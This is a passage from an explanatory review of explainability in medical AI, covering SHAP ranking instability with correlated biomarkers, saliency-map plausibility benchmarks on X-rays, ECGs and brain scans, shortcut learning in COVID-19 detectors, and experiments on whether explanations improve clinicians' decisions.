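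The 68% is the share of data sets with at least one unreliable pair, not the share of rankings that are wrong. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative estimate because 20 models miss about two thirds of the pairs whose true rate is exactly 10%. But 20 models can also wrongly flag pairs whose true rate is below 10%. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so a data set with 20 such independent pairs would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable.

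For a perfectly symmetric pair, each retraining is equally likely to rank either measurement higher, which gives the maximum flip rate of 50%. Some real pairs come close. The Wisconsin breast cancer data contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 tumour samples. The largest perimeter and the largest area in a sample have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 boosted models, their average importances differed by only 4%, and their flip rate was 48%. By contrast, mean area and mean concave points (indentations in the outline of the nucleus) have a correlation of 0.82 but very different importances, and their flip rate was 2%.

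Some of this instability came from computing each model's SHAP values on different patients. Of the 435 pairs, 162 were unstable overall, but only 102 were unstable when the patients stayed the same and just the seed changed. Switching off the random steps in boosting gave identical rankings every time. But when Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the patients, 45 pairs were unstable.

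### Gradient boosting, Lasso and random forests

Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this sequence gives an advantage to whichever correlated input the first trees happen to use. If the first tree splits on creatinine, that split also explains much of what cystatin C could have explained. Later trees, which fit the remaining errors, are then slightly more likely to split on creatinine too, and its advantage accumulates.

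Their simulations support this account. As they added trees to a single model, a correlated group's importance became increasingly concentrated in one input. The concentration did not grow when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the results. Their comparison with one very large model of about 15,000 trees is weaker evidence. That model's rankings were the least reproducible of all, but it also predicted worse than the other models and was less stable even when the inputs were uncorrelated.

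Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. It often drops one of two nearly identical inputs, but can keep both when each adds information. Caraker and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they assume that it keeps exactly one input from each correlated group, an assumption that makes the ratio between the importances infinite. The kidney models show why the choice between nearly identical inputs is arbitrary. Their weights are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so the Lasso penalty is 2 in every case and gives no reason to prefer any of them. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights instead, which gives penalties of 4, 4 and 2, so it would choose model C.

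In a random forest, each tree is trained independently on its own random sample of the data. Arbitrary choices between two equivalent markers therefore average out, and the ratio of their importances approaches 1 as the forest grows. The values become more reliable, but the order may not, because the ratio can be 1.01 in one forest and 0.99 in the next. This stability can also come with lower accuracy. In the simulations in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, random forests produced overall rankings as reproducible as those from averaged boosted models, but their prediction error was higher (0.957 compared with 0.591) and their top five inputs agreed much less from run to run.

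Neural networks start from random weights, which can also favour one input over an equivalent one. On the breast cancer data, 87% of pairs were unstable across 20 small networks. Random sampling in the SHAP calculation explains little of this, because only 11% of pairs were unstable when the calculation was repeated on one fixed network.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. A developer trains many models, averages each input's importance over them, and reports a tie when the models do not clearly rank one input above another. Their full procedure, DASH, trains 200 boosted models with varied settings, discards those that predict poorly, selects up to 30 that use the inputs differently, and averages their SHAP values.

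Simply retraining with different seeds works about as well on simulated linear data. The gap was larger on the breast cancer data, where *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* gives these rank correlations between repeated runs:

| What the developer explains | Rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| The best of 30 boosted models | 0.376 |
| An average over models with different seeds | 0.862 |
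| A random forest | 0.922 |
| An average from the full DASH procedure | 0.925 |

Averaging over even a modest number of models can help. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the importance ranking from a few good decision trees with the ranking from 10,000. On a diabetes data set, the rank correlation was 0.71 for the single best tree and 0.89 for the best 100. On a bank's data, it rose from −0.22 to 0.64.

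To decide which pairs to report as ties, Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models and computing

Z = |mean difference in importance| / (s / √M)

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them. If Z is below 1.96, the pair counts as unstable. Suppose creatinine's importance minus cystatin C's is 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.3 in five models. The mean is 0.04 and s is 0.36, so Z is about 0.25 and the developer should report a tie.

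Passing this check is weaker evidence than it seems. With only five models, a threshold of 1.96 is too low, because about 12% of pairs with no real difference would exceed it. Z also measures whether the average difference is reliable, not whether the next model will show the same order. A pair with a Z of exactly 1.96 in five models would still have a flip rate of about 19%, according to the formula in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Caraker and colleagues describe the five-model check as a quick screen with limited power.

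Averaging can require far more models when two inputs are almost equally important. Averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1% on simulated data, but the rate was still 29.8% for the largest perimeter and area in the breast cancer data. By the paper's formula, reaching 5% would take about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues also report no flips for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there was probably just one such average to compare with itself. If two inputs were exactly equally important, averaging more models would bring their importances closer together, but each would still have an even chance of ranking higher, so the rule for reporting ties is as important as the averaging.

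Another option is to report the joint contribution of the correlated inputs, which Caraker and colleagues also recommend. The two kidney markers together contribute 2 points in each of models A, B and C. This total is faithful to each model and the same for all three, and a doctor can read it as the contribution of poor kidney function.

### An average does not describe the model in use

If a hospital uses model A, the averaged attribution of (1, 1) is wrong for that model. A doctor who suspected an error in the cystatin C result would distrust the score, even though model A ignores cystatin C. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* therefore treats the averaged ranking as an audit of the model in use and recommends that developers document both rankings.

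The problem disappears if the hospital deploys the average of the models. SHAP values are linear in the model's output, so the averaged model's attributions are exactly the average of the separate models' attributions, provided that all of them use the same baseline, rule for removing inputs and output scale. For example, if the hospital averages probabilities, the SHAP values must explain probabilities, not log-odds.

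This is true of signed SHAP values but not of their absolute values. Consider two more models that give the example patient a score of 2:

| Model | Creatinine | Cystatin C |
|---|---|---|
| D: 3 × creatinine − cystatin C | 3 | −1 |
| E: 3 × cystatin C − creatinine | −1 | 3 |
| Average of the signed values | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the absolute values | 2 | 2 |

The average of models D and E is model C, whose attribution is (1, 1). Averaging the absolute values of D's and E's attributions instead gives both markers twice the importance they have in C. Of the two papers by Caraker and colleagues, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* averages signed values, while the sample code in *The Attribution Impossibility* averages absolute ones. A developer who deploys an averaged model should average the signed values across models for each patient before taking absolute values.

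### When should anyone care about retraining?

A clinician who wants to know why today's model raised an alarm does not need an explanation that also covers models nobody uses. The attribution (2, 0) is faithful to model A, ranks both markers and stays the same for as long as the hospital keeps the model. Caraker and colleagues accept that their theorem is about the Rashomon set, not any single fixed model.

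It also weakens one of their conclusions. They argue that using SHAP to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for a protected attribute such as race is no better than a coin toss when the inputs are correlated. That is true if two auditors each retrain the model and compare rankings. But an auditor with access to the deployed model can find out what that model relies on, even if a retrained version would rely on something else.

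Updating a hospital's model can matter to clinicians even when its accuracy stays the same. If they have learned to double-check creatinine whenever the alarm sounds, and the new version relies on cystatin C instead, that check no longer protects patients.

Correlation between measurements matters as soon as researchers present a ranking as a finding about a disease. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) discusses a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care. Its developers used SHAP to identify gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium as key predictors. Readers will take such a list as a statement about patients, not about one trained model. Even a stable list would not show what causes infection. The developers had first removed strongly correlated variables and then selected among the rest, partly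 with Lasso. This reduces how often the remaining variables swap ranks, but a marker may be missing from the list only because the developers kept a similar one.

Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the SHAP analysis over 1,000 resampled data sets or several random seeds, and rejecting a model if its top predictors change rank substantially. This works only if the model is retrained each time. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues with a correlation of 0.9, resampling the patients while keeping the model fixed left the flip rate at 18.8%, compared with 18.7% without resampling. Averaging over 25 retrained models reduced it to 3.7%. Rejecting the model may be the wrong response, since a good model can fail the test just because it includes two measurements of the same thing. Grouping those measurements would solve the problem without discarding the model.

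A published ranking should also reflect the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that report an input's range of importance over all good models. For models A, B and C, that range is 0 to 2 for each marker. However, *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that both the set of good models and these ranges change when researchers resample the patients. It therefore reports a distribution of importance over both good models and resampled data.

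### Marginal or conditional SHAP?

SHAP needs a rule for filling in the inputs it treats as unknown, and the choice of rule matters a great deal when inputs are correlated. Marginal SHAP uses values from randomly chosen patients, regardless of the known inputs. Conditional SHAP uses values typical of patients with the same known inputs. For example, if cystatin C is known to be high, the creatinine values it fills in will tend to be high as well.

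In model A, cystatin C has no effect on the score, so marginal SHAP gives it nothing. Conditional SHAP gives it credit for the information it carries about creatinine. If the relation between the markers is linear with correlation ρ, knowing only cystatin C raises the example patient's expected score from 0 to 2ρ. Averaging over the two orders in which the markers can become known gives an attribution of (2 − ρ, ρ). For a correlation of 0.95, the three models compare as follows:

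| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1.05, 0.95) |
| B | (0, 2) | (0.95, 1.05) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Conditional SHAP gives almost the same values for all three models, but the order of the markers still differs between A and B. This agrees with another theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*, which shows that conditional SHAP does not solve the problem when two inputs have equal effects and symmetric causal roles.

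The paper's experiments on this point are much less informative. They compare "marginal" with "interventional" SHAP, but *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* itself describes the interventional version as using marginal distributions. Caraker and colleagues warn that the software does not exactly implement conditional SHAP. Their simulations also give conflicting results on how much two effects must differ before their order is stable. When the correlation is 0.9 and the effects differ by 0.2, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

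Marginal SHAP, like the deletion test, runs the model on unrealistic cases, such as very high creatinine with normal cystatin C, while conditional SHAP credits inputs that the model never uses. Marginal SHAP therefore suits an auditor who wants to know which measurements affect the score, or a doctor who suspects a laboratory error. Conditional SHAP suits a researcher who wants to know how much information each marker gives about the predicted risk, even if the model doesn't use it directly.

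## Does an explanation that looks right to a doctor show what the model used?

Researchers usually check whether an explanation makes medical sense by comparing it with what an expert would point to. This comparison measures plausibility and is often informal. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies and found that five had judged their explanations only by eye. But even a careful comparison may not show what the model relied on.

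### How researchers measure plausibility

For images, a common measure is intersection over union, which Elangovan and Ting used to compare two heatmaps. Here it measures the overlap between an expert's outline and the part of a heatmap above some threshold.

If a radiologist outlines 10 square centimetres and the heatmap marks 40 square centimetres that include the whole outlined area, the overlap is 0.25. The hit rate is the share of images in which the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outline. It is more lenient, because the same oversized heatmap may count as a hit.

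Testers can also skip the threshold and calculate what share of the total attribution falls inside the expected region. This also works for other data, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity as a curve. For many conditions, clinical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat a doctor should inspect.

Experts can also rate the maps directly. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans in a blinded evaluation. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

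Most of these measures require someone to decide in advance where the explanation should point, which is difficult for some tasks. Pesapane and colleagues describe an analysis of a model that predicts future breast cancer. The model's attributions resembled a search for a lesion when the cancer was less than about a year away, but reflected general features such as breast density when it was more than three years away. An outline of the eventual tumour would be the wrong standard for those long-range predictions. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* accepts attribution anywhere inside the brain to avoid favouring regions already linked to the disease in the literature, but this makes the test very easy to pass.

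### Seven heatmap methods and ten chest X-ray findings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or tubes and other support devices. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The main comparison used only images in which the model had correctly detected the finding.

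Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network did best overall, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76.2% lower and the hit rate was 65.9% lower. Overlap was worse for findings that were small, elongated or irregular.

Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the second group's for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Its hit rate was not significantly higher for any finding. Radiologists use some discretion when they draw boundaries, so Grad-CAM's higher overlap may partly reflect disagreement between the two groups about where the edges were.

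The network recognised support devices very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but Grad-CAM's overlap for them was only 0.163. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain much of this. Its cells are about 2.5 centimetres wide, so a heatmap that marked exactly the cells along a 5-millimetre tube would have an overlap of only about 0.2, even if the network relied entirely on the tube.

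Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency-map methods on two sets of chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps located abnormalities, whether randomising the network's weights changed them, and whether separately trained networks gave similar maps. For locating abnormalities, they recommended a detection or segmentation model, which learns from marked examples, instead of a classifier's heatmap.

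Later studies found similar weaknesses in other kinds of images. In a mammography benchmark that Pesapane and colleagues cite, the brightest point fell inside the radiologist's box in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) compared 13 methods on 20 metrics, including six for plausibility. Grad-CAM and its relatives often highlighted tissue outside the tumour, while LIME, occlusion and a version of SHAP marked the wrong place or only part of the tumour. Some of the highlighting outside the tumour may not be a mistake, since the surrounding tissue could help a model predict how patients will fare.

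### Why neither a low nor a high score is conclusive

Suppose a model's diagnoses are all correct but its heatmaps are far from the lesions. The model may be using a shortcut, which the heatmaps correctly reveal, according to Saporta and colleagues. It may instead be using the lesions while the heatmaps fail to show it. They call this case "our nightmare scenario", because a bad explanation would lead people to reject a sound model. The third possibility is that both the model and the heatmaps are at fault.

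*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations in clinical software, suggests overlap and hit rate as measures of an explanation's "correctness". Overlap and hit rate measure correctness only if the model used the outlined region.

A high overlap score can also mislead, because the heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray. A fixed picture of an average heart would overlap well with most outlines of enlarged hearts, even though it contains no information about the model. Some real heatmaps also respond too little to what the model does. Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in a way that lowered a commercial prototype's area under the ROC curve by 8.6% without affecting its saliency maps (*Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*).

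Testers can resolve the ambiguity if they know where the model's evidence must be. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) created such a test using about 45,000 brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, and first processed each measurement to make it specific to its region. When they removed that region from the scans, the networks' accuracy fell to almost zero. An explanation method that highlighted other parts of the brain was therefore wrong about what the network had used.

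SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, while Grad-CAM often failed to identify the right region. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer to divide it among the inputs, highlighted many unrelated regions. Its false patterns often appeared on both sides of the brain, so a doctor could easily mistake them for a widespread disease effect.

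On everyday photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM scored well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues suggest that LRP and Grad-CAM suit pictures of distinct objects with sharp edges, while brain scans often contain subtle and diffuse features. But the photographs were a weaker test of faithfulness, because a network can recognise an object partly from its background.

Siegel and colleagues also combined measurements from several regions into "artificial diseases" to test explanations of more widespread patterns. As with other known-answer tests, a failure is more informative than a success.

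### Clinical guidelines as the standard for ECGs

Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, used cardiology guidelines to evaluate 13 gradient-based methods. They trained four networks, each to recognise one heart condition, and combined the explanations of many correctly classified heartbeats. Coverage is the share of positive attribution that falls in the part of the heartbeat named by the guidelines. Because these parts differ in length, Gumpfer and colleagues corrected for chance:

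normalised coverage = (coverage − chance) / (100% − chance)

A random explanation scores 0%, and one that lies entirely inside the correct part of the ECG curve scores 100%. Ischaemia (reduced blood supply to the heart muscle) shows in the ST segment, a low stretch of the curve after the tall spike of each beat. Right bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical conduction) changes the shape of the spike.

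| Explanation | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with SIGN | 41.5% | 80.9% |
| Plain gradient | −8.6% | 53.1% |
| Integrated gradients | −14.6% | 94.4% |
| Standard LRP | −54.0% | 95.6% |
| The ECG curve itself | −4.8% | 42.3% |

The last row uses the height of the curve as the explanation. The height contains no information about the network, yet it scores much better than chance on right bundle branch block. Integrated gradients and standard LRP score over 90% there, but their attributions also largely follow the height of the curve. Both methods depend on how far the signal is from a baseline, so a low segment tends to get little attribution even if the network is sensitive to it.

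Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one condition. Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by their worst result because a method with a good average can still fail on the condition a patient has.

The SIGN variant replaces the signal's value with its sign, so small and large deflections count equally. For ischaemia, it raised LRP's coverage of the ST segment from 4.6% to 63.8%. The network and recordings were the same, so the difference came from the methods, as Gumpfer and colleagues conclude. But this doesn't show which figure better reflects how much the network used the segment. SIGN could exaggerate the role of a segment that the network uses only slightly. Gumpfer and colleagues say that they tested plausibility, not faithfulness, and that even a method with high coverage could highlight regions the model does not use.

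### Plausibility, stability and faithfulness side by side

Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, measured all three properties for explanations of ECG models. They trained two identical networks to detect heartbeats with a prolonged QT interval, which can lead to a fatal rhythm, using pictures of single beats from 22 volunteers. One was given plain curves, and the other was given the same curves with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a clinical risk chart. The researchers then tested both networks on ECGs from people with epilepsy in UK Biobank.

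The table gives median scores for the network that uses coloured images, on at-risk beats from the first visit. Localisation measures how well the explanation focuses on the QT region, stability means input stability, and faithfulness measures how much the predicted risk falls when testers disturb the highlighted parts.

| Method | Localisation | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.897 | 0.985 | 0.617 |
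| Occlusion | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.801 | 0.739 | 0.628 |
| LRP | 0.736 | 0.006 | 0.517 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.693 | 0.999 | 0.003 |

Grad-CAM was almost perfectly stable and its localisation was only slightly worse than LRP's, but disturbing the parts it highlighted barely changed the prediction. Hutchinson and colleagues blame this on Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which is poorly suited to a thin curve. LRP was more faithful, but only moderately so, and had almost no stability.

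A faithfulness score can also depend on whether the model detected the disease. All eight methods scored higher with coloured images, and occlusion rose from −0.630 to 0.818. But the network with coloured images detected 85 of the 125 at-risk beats, compared with 23 for the other network. If a network already gives a beat a low risk, disturbing the image can't lower that risk much further. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, coloured images no longer had an advantage in faithfulness, and three methods scored lower with them. Missed detections cannot explain Grad-CAM's score near zero, because the other seven methods all scored above 0.5 on the same beats and network.

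The advantages in localisation and stability persisted on those 20 beats for six of the seven methods. But the coloured area is also the region that counts as correct, so a method that mainly reacts to colour or edges could score well whatever the network had learned. Guided backpropagation, the method that acted as an edge detector in the randomisation test, had the second-best localisation.

### Can a computer estimate clinical relevance?

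Expert judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so a metric that a computer could calculate instead would be useful. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) tested seven candidate metrics on eight explanation methods, including gradient-based methods and methods that break the output down layer by layer. The tests used brain MRI scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, and covered two prediction tasks and several network architectures.

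They first compared each metric with three kinds of clinical evidence:

- voxel-based morphometry, a statistical comparison of brain tissue point by point;
- associations with the volumes of whole brain regions;
- assessments by expert radiologists.

Many widely used metrics had a negligible correlation with this evidence. The researchers also examined how much computation the metrics needed, how stable their results were, and whether they reflected the quality of the explanation method or just the architecture of the network. Architecture had a significant effect on many of the metrics, so a buyer who used one of these to compare explanations from two products could end up comparing the networks instead.

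Only one metric, which *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* calls robustness, did well throughout. It measures stability when a model is retrained from different random starting weights. It agreed strongly with all three kinds of clinical evidence, separated the quality of the explanation method from the effect of the architecture, and was efficient to compute. The paper concludes that robustness can stand in for clinical validity.

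This is good evidence that retraining stability predicts plausibility on these brain scans. It doesn't establish faithfulness, because all three kinds of evidence concern where an explanation should point according to anatomy or experts, not what a network used. The correlation would be expected if every retrained network learns the same real signs of disease, because a faithful method would then highlight those signs each time, while a method that adds random noise would be less stable and less plausible.

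But an unfaithful method could also score well. An edge detector ignores the network's weights, so retraining would not change its maps. On a brain scan, it would trace the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that enlarge as the brain shrinks with age or Alzheimer's disease, so its maps might also agree with the anatomy. Testers could detect this by running the randomisation test as well.

A faithful method can also have low retraining stability, as with the kidney models. Measurements from different parts of a brain scan are often strongly correlated too, so equally accurate networks may rely on different regions. Low stability would then be a reason to investigate the networks, not necessarily to reject the explanation method.

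*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviewed 75 brain imaging studies and found that 62 had not tested any kind of explanation stability.

### When an implausible explanation is the useful one

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the diagnosis.

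DeGrave and colleagues explained the predictions with expected gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. Many of these maps would have scored badly against a radiologist's outline of infected lung. The maps alone would also have left it unclear whether the networks or the explanation method was at fault.

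To find out, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, making the odds about a million times higher, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, making them about 280 times lower. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size. According to the reported p-values, none of 1,000 random swaps had as strong an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

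DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative model to make negative images look positive and the reverse. The model often added or removed side markers, and it changed the brightness of the image borders. It also changed the lungs, so the images contained signs of disease that a network could learn.

Testing the networks at other hospitals would not have exposed every possible shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals too. If either was also associated with COVID-19 there, a model could use it without losing accuracy.

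A developer who chose an explanation method for its plausibility might choose one that hides the model's faults. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, often in the lower lungs. More detailed gradient maps of the same network highlighted similar regions, but also heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. These details make the maps less convincing to a doctor, but a developer can use them to decide what to erase from the image before running the network again.

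## Can clinicians act on an explanation, and does it improve their decisions?

A developer who distrusts a heatmap can erase part of the image and rerun the network, but a clinician usually has to decide what to do for the patient without that check. An explanation can help with this decision. If a risk score depends mainly on a high lactate, the doctor can repeat the blood test. If the heatmap for a pneumonia diagnosis highlights the shoulder, the radiologist can overrule the model or order another scan. An explanation may even seem to recommend a treatment. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls explainability clinically actionable only when it helps clinicians and patients understand when to accept, question or disregard a recommendation.

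How much persuasion a doctor needs depends on the decision. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a seemingly benign lesion if an AI model classified it as malignant. If a lesion looked suspicious but the model classified it as benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. This caution makes sense because missing a melanoma is far worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. But it also means that even a very clear explanation of a benign result may not change the decision to biopsy.

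### What drives a prediction and what causes an illness

The pneumothorax models described earlier relied on chest drains. A faithful attribution would assign much of the prediction to the drain. Removing the drain would lower the predicted probability of pneumothorax, but it would also endanger the patient, because the drain treats the collapsed lung.

Few doctors would make that mistake, but it is easier to make with laboratory values. Suppose poor circulation raises a patient's risk of death from 10% to 40% and always raises lactate, while the lactate itself does no harm. A model that receives only the lactate result predicts a risk of 40% if it is raised and 10% if it isn't. With a normal lactate as the baseline, the attribution to lactate is 30 percentage points. This explanation is faithful and stable, and most doctors would find it plausible. Two imaginary drugs show what it leaves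 out:

| Treatment | Predicted risk | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| A drug that only clears lactate from the blood | 10% | 40% |
| A drug that restores the circulation | 10% | 10% |

The attribution gives no reason to prefer the second drug to the first. It compares the model's output for this patient with its output for the same patient with a normal lactate. The choice of treatment depends on a different quantity:

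E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Here Y is the outcome, such as death, and T is 1 if the patient gets the drug and 0 if not. The "do" means that someone sets the treatment, rather than just observing which patients received it. Researchers estimate this difference from randomised trials, or from patient records combined with assumptions about what causes what. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model can't provide this estimate. The attribution to lactate is a good reason to look for the cause of the raised value, but not to treat the value itself.

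### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often want information that an attribution lacks. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, describes earlier research on a model that recommended treatments for sepsis. Clinicians rated the model as more useful, and were more confident, when it listed the important features alongside its recommendation. When they thought aloud about their decisions, they found comparisons between alternative treatments particularly persuasive. To provide such comparisons, a developer would need to estimate what each treatment does, not just what the model relies on.

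Specialists also want explanations in their own terms. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, gastroenterologists preferred explanations based on clinical concepts to gradient-based heatmaps. In another, ten radiologists rated attribution maps of prostate MRI scans poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places.

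Some clinicians don't want an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The model explained its estimates by showing parts of training images that resembled parts of the new image. One participant wrote that if the algorithm had proved accurate, no further explanation was necessary. Another found the explanations very confusing, and a third wrote that they "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

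Clinicians' opinions don't reliably show what they have understood. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists looked at six types of model output and often overestimated how well they understood them. Finding out whether an explanation improves decisions requires an experiment.

### How much does the explanation add to the prediction?

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make with a prediction and its explanation to those they make with the prediction alone. If researchers compare only with unaided clinicians, the measured effect also includes the benefit of the prediction.

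The largest experiment with clinicians did make this comparison. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All of them saw a model's ratings for some patients, and a random half also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them.

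In three smaller studies, the same clinicians saw the same cases three times, first without help, then with a prediction, and finally with both a prediction and an explanation. In a study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 25 brain MRI scans, with a SmoothGrad map as the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues used this design for estimating fetal age, with 65 images. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 cases and measured how far their doses were from an expert panel's.

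| Study and measure | Unaided | With the prediction | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues: correct diagnoses | 73% | about 76% | about 77% |
| Neurosurgeons: correct diagnoses | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nicolson and colleagues: error in fetal age | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| He and colleagues: error in insulin dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

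In each of the three smaller studies, the change from the second column to the third was not statistically significant. The explanations may not have caused it, because they always came last, after the clinicians had already seen the cases twice. In the neurosurgeon study, 31% of the decision changes made after the explanation were in the wrong direction.

The insulin study looks the most promising, since adding the explanation reduced the error almost as much as adding the dose did. Only the full system, with both dose and explanation, was significantly better than no help. But with eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a real benefit or exaggerated a small one.

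Saliency maps have had better results elsewhere than the modest ones above. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, in which the maps helped radiologists.

### When the model is wrong

Jabbour and colleagues also tested deliberately biased models. One had learned to predict the patient's age, but the researchers presented its output as a probability of pneumonia, so it rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have the disease. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The biased models reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps did not help them regain it.

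Here the explanations pointed to the real fault, but clinicians still didn't catch it. A heatmap can highlight the bones without showing that the model was using them to guess the patient's age. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The developers who found the COVID-19 shortcuts also needed experiments to interpret their maps, and a clinician with one patient can't run those.

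*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation in two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, both with and without a model's help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was always right about ten and wrong about two. Each participant saw the model's prediction either alone or with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images that had the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model.

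The 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations mainly made people follow the model more often, without helping them tell good advice from bad. The written reasons were the most persuasive, and lay people trusted them even when dermatologists had rated them poor.

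The overall effect then depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of correct predictions,

average effect = p × gain when right − (1 − p) × loss when wrong

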